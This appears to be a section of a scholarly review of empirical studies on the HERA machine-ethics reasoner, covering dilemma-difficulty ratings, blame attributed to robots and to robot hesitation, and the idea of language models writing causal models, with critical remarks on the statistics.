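Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw three pairs of dilemmas. They chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that the aim was to save lives, then rated how much harder it was on a slider from 0 ("hardly more difficult") to 100 ("extremely more difficult"). The p-values in the table are recalculated from the published counts with an exact two-sided binomial test.

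| Pair | Found the first harder | Found the second harder | Mean slider ratings of the two groups | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 | 30 | 72 and 60 | 1 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 | 22 | 58 and 51 | 0.052 |
| Switch and boat | 44 | 16 | 50 and 44 | 0.0004 |

Both comparisons with the boat go in the predicted direction. Kuhnert and colleagues report both as significant, but the p-value for the comparison between the pregnancy and the boat is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

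They interpret the even split between the pregnancy and the switch as a sign that the two are equally difficult. The slider ratings make this doubtful. If the dilemmas were equally difficult, participants should have answered "hardly more difficult", yet this pair received the highest ratings of all. Half of the participants may have found the pregnancy much harder and the other half the switch. (The published table of ratings describes them as the difficulty of the chosen dilemma itself, which would make them less surprising.)

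The sample is also small for showing that two dilemmas are equally hard. If 60% of people really found one harder, a study of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

The experiment did not include the aeroplane dilemma, so the boat dilemma was the only one tested in which the victim would have died anyway. Some other feature of the boat story could therefore explain why people found it easier. Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with larger samples and better-balanced materials.

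Despite the paper's title, the prediction does not depend on a definition of causation. The Pareto principle compares outcomes, and a list of who dies under each option would sort the dilemmas into the same two groups. The experiment therefore doesn't help decide whether HERA should use the but-for test.

The 2018 conference abstract *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues) reports the same pairs of dilemmas, number of participants and pattern of results as the 2017 experiment. It seems to describe that experiment again rather than a replication.

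### Blame for a robot's decision

Other studies examined how people react to robots that face moral dilemmas. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had 30 students, aged 19 to 32, talk with IMMANUEL, the robot head that Lindner and colleagues had connected to HERA. The robot told four stories about robot "colleagues":

- A care robot can lie to an elderly man to make him live more healthily.
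- A robot in a coal mine can divert a train, which saves four miners and kills one.
- A shopping robot receives 10 euros too much in change, which it can return or donate to an orphanage.
- A childcare robot can let a child watch a film that the parent has forbidden.

After each story, the students said what the robot should do, heard what it had done, and rated how much blame it deserved. Each student heard two stories in which the robot took the action in question and two in which it did not.

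| Action | Wanted the robot to do it | Median blame if it did | Median blame if it did not | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 | 0.042 |
| Divert the train | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Donate the extra change | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 | < 0.001 |
| Allow the film | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 | < 0.001 |

The differences for the change and the film are clear. The difference for the lie is not significant after correcting for four comparisons, and there is no significant difference for the train.

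In this study, an experimenter sat behind the participants and played recorded sentences. Wächter and Lindner did not use the robot's autonomous mode, so the study did not test HERA. The results concern what people think of a robot's decision, not whether a causal model leads to the right one.

The students' preferences can still be compared with HERA's verdicts. In the coal mine dilemma, 24 of the 30 students wanted to divert the train. The dilemma has the same structure as the switch case, so the do-no-harm principle forbids diverting the train, while double effect permits it, with a sum of −1 + 4 = 3. In Lindner and colleagues' model of the lie, both principles forbid lying, but the students were almost evenly divided.

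The students also gave reasons that HERA's model of the lie leaves out. They mentioned seven times that the man alone was responsible for his health and five times that lying would betray his trust, compared with nine mentions of the lie being useful. In the coal mine dilemma, students compared the number of deaths in 13 arguments, and in four they described diverting the train as actively killing the single miner.

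Wächter and Lindner then estimated how much blame robots with different moral theories would receive by adding up the median blame ratings for the decisions each would make. The total can range from 40 to 235. A utilitarian robot scores 215. A robot with the rules "do not lie", "respect your parents", "be honest" and "do not cause harm" scores 60, of which 50 come from obeying the rule against harm in the coal mine dilemma. A robot that ranks values such as conformity and tradition scores between 40 and 65.

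The ranking is less informative than it appears from these numbers. Wächter and Lindner decided by hand what each theory would recommend. Their utilitarian robot allows the film because the child would enjoy it, but a utilitarian could also count the film's effect on the child or the parent's loss of trust. They also used the same blame ratings to order the values and to score that order. When two values tie, they can pick the less blameworthy option, which guarantees the minimum score of 40.

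An earlier online study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Wächter and Lindner describe, used a similar train dilemma with different agents. People blamed a human or a humanoid robot more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving it alone. The causal structure was the same each time, and HERA's models do not represent the agent's appearance, so HERA would give all three agents the same verdict.

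### Robots that argue or hesitate

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people and the robot IMMANUEL discuss whether a lie was permissible. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant and asked for a justification.

Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments were initially more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Both groups included people who argued for lying and people who argued against it, so a person's general moral outlook did not determine which side they took. Since the robot contradicted people whichever side they took, the study measured their response to disagreement and could not show whether HERA's verdict on lying was correct.

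Stellmach and Lindner (2018), in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, examined the effect of a robot's hesitation separately. They recruited 80 German-speaking participants through social media. The participants were about 34 years old on average, and most had never had contact with robots. They watched a video in which a robot explained a version of the trolley dilemma and its own decision, sounding either certain or uncertain. They then rated how much blame the robot deserved, how wrong its action was, and their impression of it.

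According to the abstract in Lindner's list of publications, participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same action. Uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they considered the action. Stellmach and Lindner had expected a hesitant robot to seem warmer, more competent and more moral, but they found no significant effect on people's impression of it.

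The robot's decision and its consequences were the same in both videos, so a model of what the action caused would also be the same. Blame evidently depends on more than those effects. This matters for HERA's method of handling uncertain values, which might give 80% confidence that an action is permissible. People could blame a robot more if it stated that figure.

### Models written by language models

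People wrote all the models in the table of test cases. A language model could do some of this work, since it can turn a written story into formal rules. In Zhong and colleagues' Principles2Plan, a language model already proposes the ethical rules but not the planning problem.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a symbolic moral module placed around an AI agent such as a therapy assistant. The module ranks reasons, such as a patient's privacy and stated wishes, and does not use a causal test of harm. A full evaluation is still to come.

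A useful test of how accurately a language model writes causal models would have to check what its equations predict under interventions, as well as the outcome they predict for each option. In the aeroplane case, "shoot ∨ refrain" and "shoot ∨ ¬shoot" predict the same deaths for both options but lead to opposite do-no-harm verdicts on shooting. The interventions would therefore have to include combinations that match none of the options, such as neither shooting nor refraining. The story does not describe those combinations, so the person marking the answers would first have to decide what should happen in them.
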